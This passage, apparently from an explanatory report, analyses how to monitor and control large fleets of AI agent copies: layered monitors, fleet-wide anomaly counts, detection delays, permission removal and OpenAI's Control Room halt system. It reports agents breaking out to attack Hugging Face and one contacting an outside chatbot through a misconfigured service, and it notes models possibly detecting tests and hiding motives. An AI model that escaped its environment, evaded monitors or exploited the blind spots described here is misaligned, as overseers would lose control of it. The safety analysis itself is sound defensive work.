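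A second, more careful monitor can look at only the flagged runs. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms, a person has about ten left to check. The second monitor can use much more compute on each run, since it reads only one run in 1,000. But each stage may miss the harmful run. If each catches 90 percent of harmful runs, and their misses are independent, the two together catch 81 percent.

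OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the system had four automated layers before a human response.

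Extra monitors help less if they have the same blind spots. Nagaraj and Lee find that adding monitors reduces errors only to a certain level, similar to the floor on a large fleet's losses, because it averages out the monitors' separate errors but leaves the shared ones. An operator who already has one copy of a model watching the billing agents would probably gain more from a simple rule that no agent may delete a table than from a second copy.

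If copies are disposable and their runs are safe to interrupt, the operator can afford to stop every flagged run. If each run is worth $5, stopping all 1,001 flagged runs costs about $5,000, which is worthwhile if one of them would have done $10 million of damage.

### Checking a sample, every run or the whole fleet

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing every run. If an operator reviews 1 percent of a million runs, and 1 run in 1,000 has a fault, the sample will contain about ten examples. That is enough to notice the problem and roughly estimate how common it is. But if only one run in the million is harmful, there is a 99 percent chance that the sample won't include it. Sampling therefore suits frequent mistakes that someone can correct later, such as badly formatted invoices.

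Checking every run can catch much rarer events than checking a sample, and can sometimes stop them. But a monitor that reads runs one at a time may find nothing odd in any of them. One copy leaving a short note in a shared folder looks harmless, but if fifty copies leave notes there within an hour, they are probably communicating.

Counting unusual requests across the fleet can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 normally asks for access to the payroll server, and the fleet completes 10,000 runs an hour. The operator should see about one such request every ten hours. If the runs are independent, the chance of five or more in a particular hour is less than 1 in 10 million. Five requests in an hour therefore almost certainly have a common cause, although none of them would be alarming alone.

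An unusual fleet-wide count may have an innocent cause, such as new instructions that mention the payroll server, so someone still has to find the cause. These counts also miss a single copy that causes serious harm on its own. They work best alongside checks on every run, and they take little effort because the operator only has to count requests, errors and shared files.

Someone has to be in a position to monitor the copies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can control all of them. When several organisations put their agents on a shared platform, each has less control, and on the open internet no central authority controls all the agents. The study also warns that agents can overload human oversight faster than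 people can intervene, which could happen even in a company that controls all its agents.

### What detection cannot prevent

An alarm has to come early enough for someone to act on it. For harm that builds up gradually, Nagaraj and Lee give a simple condition:

time to detect + time to react < time until the harm passes the acceptable limit

Suppose a faulty agent sends one wrong bill a minute, and the company can tolerate 60. If the monitor takes 20 minutes to detect the fault and the staff take another 15 minutes to stop the agent, it sends 35 wrong bills. If the staff take an hour instead, it sends 80, which is more than the company can tolerate.

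Four monitors that each check once an hour, all on the hour, leave gaps of 60 minutes. If they take turns at even intervals, the longest gap is 15 minutes. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, taking turns shortens the longest gap but not the statistical delay in detecting a problem.

Some acts leave no time to react. Once an agent has sent a payment that the bank can't recall, there is nothing left to interrupt. Nagaraj and Lee treat such acts as random events with an average rate λ (lambda). The chance of at least one in a period of length *T* is:

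1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)

If a fleet commits an irreversible act once in 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31 percent. Adding monitors or stopping copies faster wouldn't lower that chance. Removing the dangerous permission from nine copies in ten would cut the rate to about a tenth, and the chance to less than 4 percent. Nagaraj and Lee compare removing permissions with the practice of trading firms, which block oversized orders before they reach the market because monitoring afterwards can't undo a completed trade.

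The conclusion depends on the assumption that an operator cannot change λ while the copies are running. That is reasonable for an act that comes without warning and takes effect at once, but many acts that people call irreversible give some warning or take effect after a delay. A bank, for example, can hold each transfer for ten minutes so that a monitor has time to cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee themselves assume that monitors can read what an agent attempts before it reaches any gate that might block it. They would presumably count a gate in front of every transfer as prevention, since the operator installs it in advance, but a monitor or a person must still recognise a bad transfer for the gate to work.

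Warning signs may also precede an irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee assume an agent that has started to misbehave is not noticeably more likely to commit one. In July, however, the agents exchanged messages for about three days before breaking into Hugging Face, and stopping them on the first day would very probably have prevented the break-in.

The formula also accounts only for whether any irreversible act happens, but a fleet can commit many. Suppose a faulty instruction leads 1,000 copies to delete one customer's records each, and together they delete ten customers' records a minute. An operator who halts the fleet after five minutes loses 50 customers' records instead of 1,000. Detection can therefore greatly reduce repeated irreversible harm, though it cannot prevent a single catastrophe that comes without warning.

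### Matching the safeguard to the failure

| Failure | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy crashes cleanly | Restart it | It crashes again if the cause remains |
| Trouble spreads between copies | Isolate copies or small groups | A shared tool can reconnect them |
| Every copy has the same flaw | Release gradually and use several models | Some flaws appear late, and different models share some mistakes |
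| A copy could do irreversible harm | Remove the permission or require approval | The copy becomes less useful, and people approve requests too readily |
| Small risks add up over many runs | Limit the number of runs | Less work gets done |

Splitting a fleet of copies into isolated groups can greatly reduce the number of incidents. If each incident sets off η others on average, each original incident leads to a total of 1/(1 − η), counting itself, or ten when η is 0.9. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, splitting the fleet into three separate groups cuts η from 0.9 to 0.3 and the total to about 1.4. This assumes that copies don't replace their lost connections with new ones inside their group. Isolation suits copies that do separate jobs, but agents that have to work together need some contact, and a named safety lead may help them more.

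The rule of three gives a rough idea of how long a gradual release should take. If the first 100 copies do ten tasks a day for three days without a failure, the operator has 3,000 clean runs and still can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a full fleet of 10,000 copies would have about 100 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take the first 100 copies 300 days, but 1,000 copies could do it in 30. An operator can therefore expand in steps, using the results from each group of copies as evidence for releasing the next.

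Having people approve the actions of many copies takes a lot of reviewers. If 1,000 copies each ask permission five times a day, and each request takes two minutes to check, the operator needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Each would see 240 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and might well start approving them out of habit. It seems better to remove every permission a copy can do without, and save human approval for the few irreversible actions the job requires.

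Operators should limit the number of runs as well as the number of copies. An operator who allows 100 copies at a time still gets 14,400 runs a day if each run takes ten minutes. If each run has a chance *p* of a serious accident, and the operator accepts a small chance ε of any such accident, the operator can allow about ε/*p* runs in total. If the only evidence about *p* is a test of *n* runs with no serious accidents, *p* could be as high as 3/*n*, and an operator who accepts a 1 percent chance may allow only *n*/300 runs. That means 300 accident-free test runs for every real one, which few businesses could justify. In practice, operators of large fleets therefore have to limit the damage each run can do as well as the number of runs.

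### What developers do now

OpenAI has published the most detail, largely because of the July attack. In August it said it had strengthened the isolation of its research systems, removed some vulnerable shared services, and designed its network controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to get past the barriers. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It also uses larger fleets of agents in research than customers normally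 do, and gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's employees then use the model outside the sealed environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious activity across several accounts, which is a way to monitor many copies together.

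#### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models' work across its research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

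If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. This protection applies to all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Because the off switch is in the servers, it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop, which satisfies Candea and Fox's demand for a switch outside the program. But blocking a model's output presumably doesn't stop a command that an agent has already started.

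Deciding to stop an agent may take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 900 actions in that time, compared with three or four in 35 seconds.

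Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff didn't follow the rule. After the September case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. Control Room makes it faster to carry out a decision, but the case suggests that OpenAI also needs to decide faster, perhaps by letting the monitors pause jobs themselves, as it now does when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

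#### What remains unproven

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. In August 2026 the two companies disagreed about how much they could rely on their safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training, while Anthropic argued in a risk report that its own measures made a pause unnecessary as long as they kept working.

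OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues training its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it's hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody could study beforehand.

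OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring, simulations of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each has limits. One concern is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also miss its motives. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in August that the reasoning doesn't always reflect those motives accurately.

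The harm that monitors miss is the hardest to measure. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. If a monitor caught all 300 simulated attacks in a test, it could still miss up to 1 in 100 attacks of the same kind, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. It might miss a much larger share of attacks that nobody had thought to simulate.
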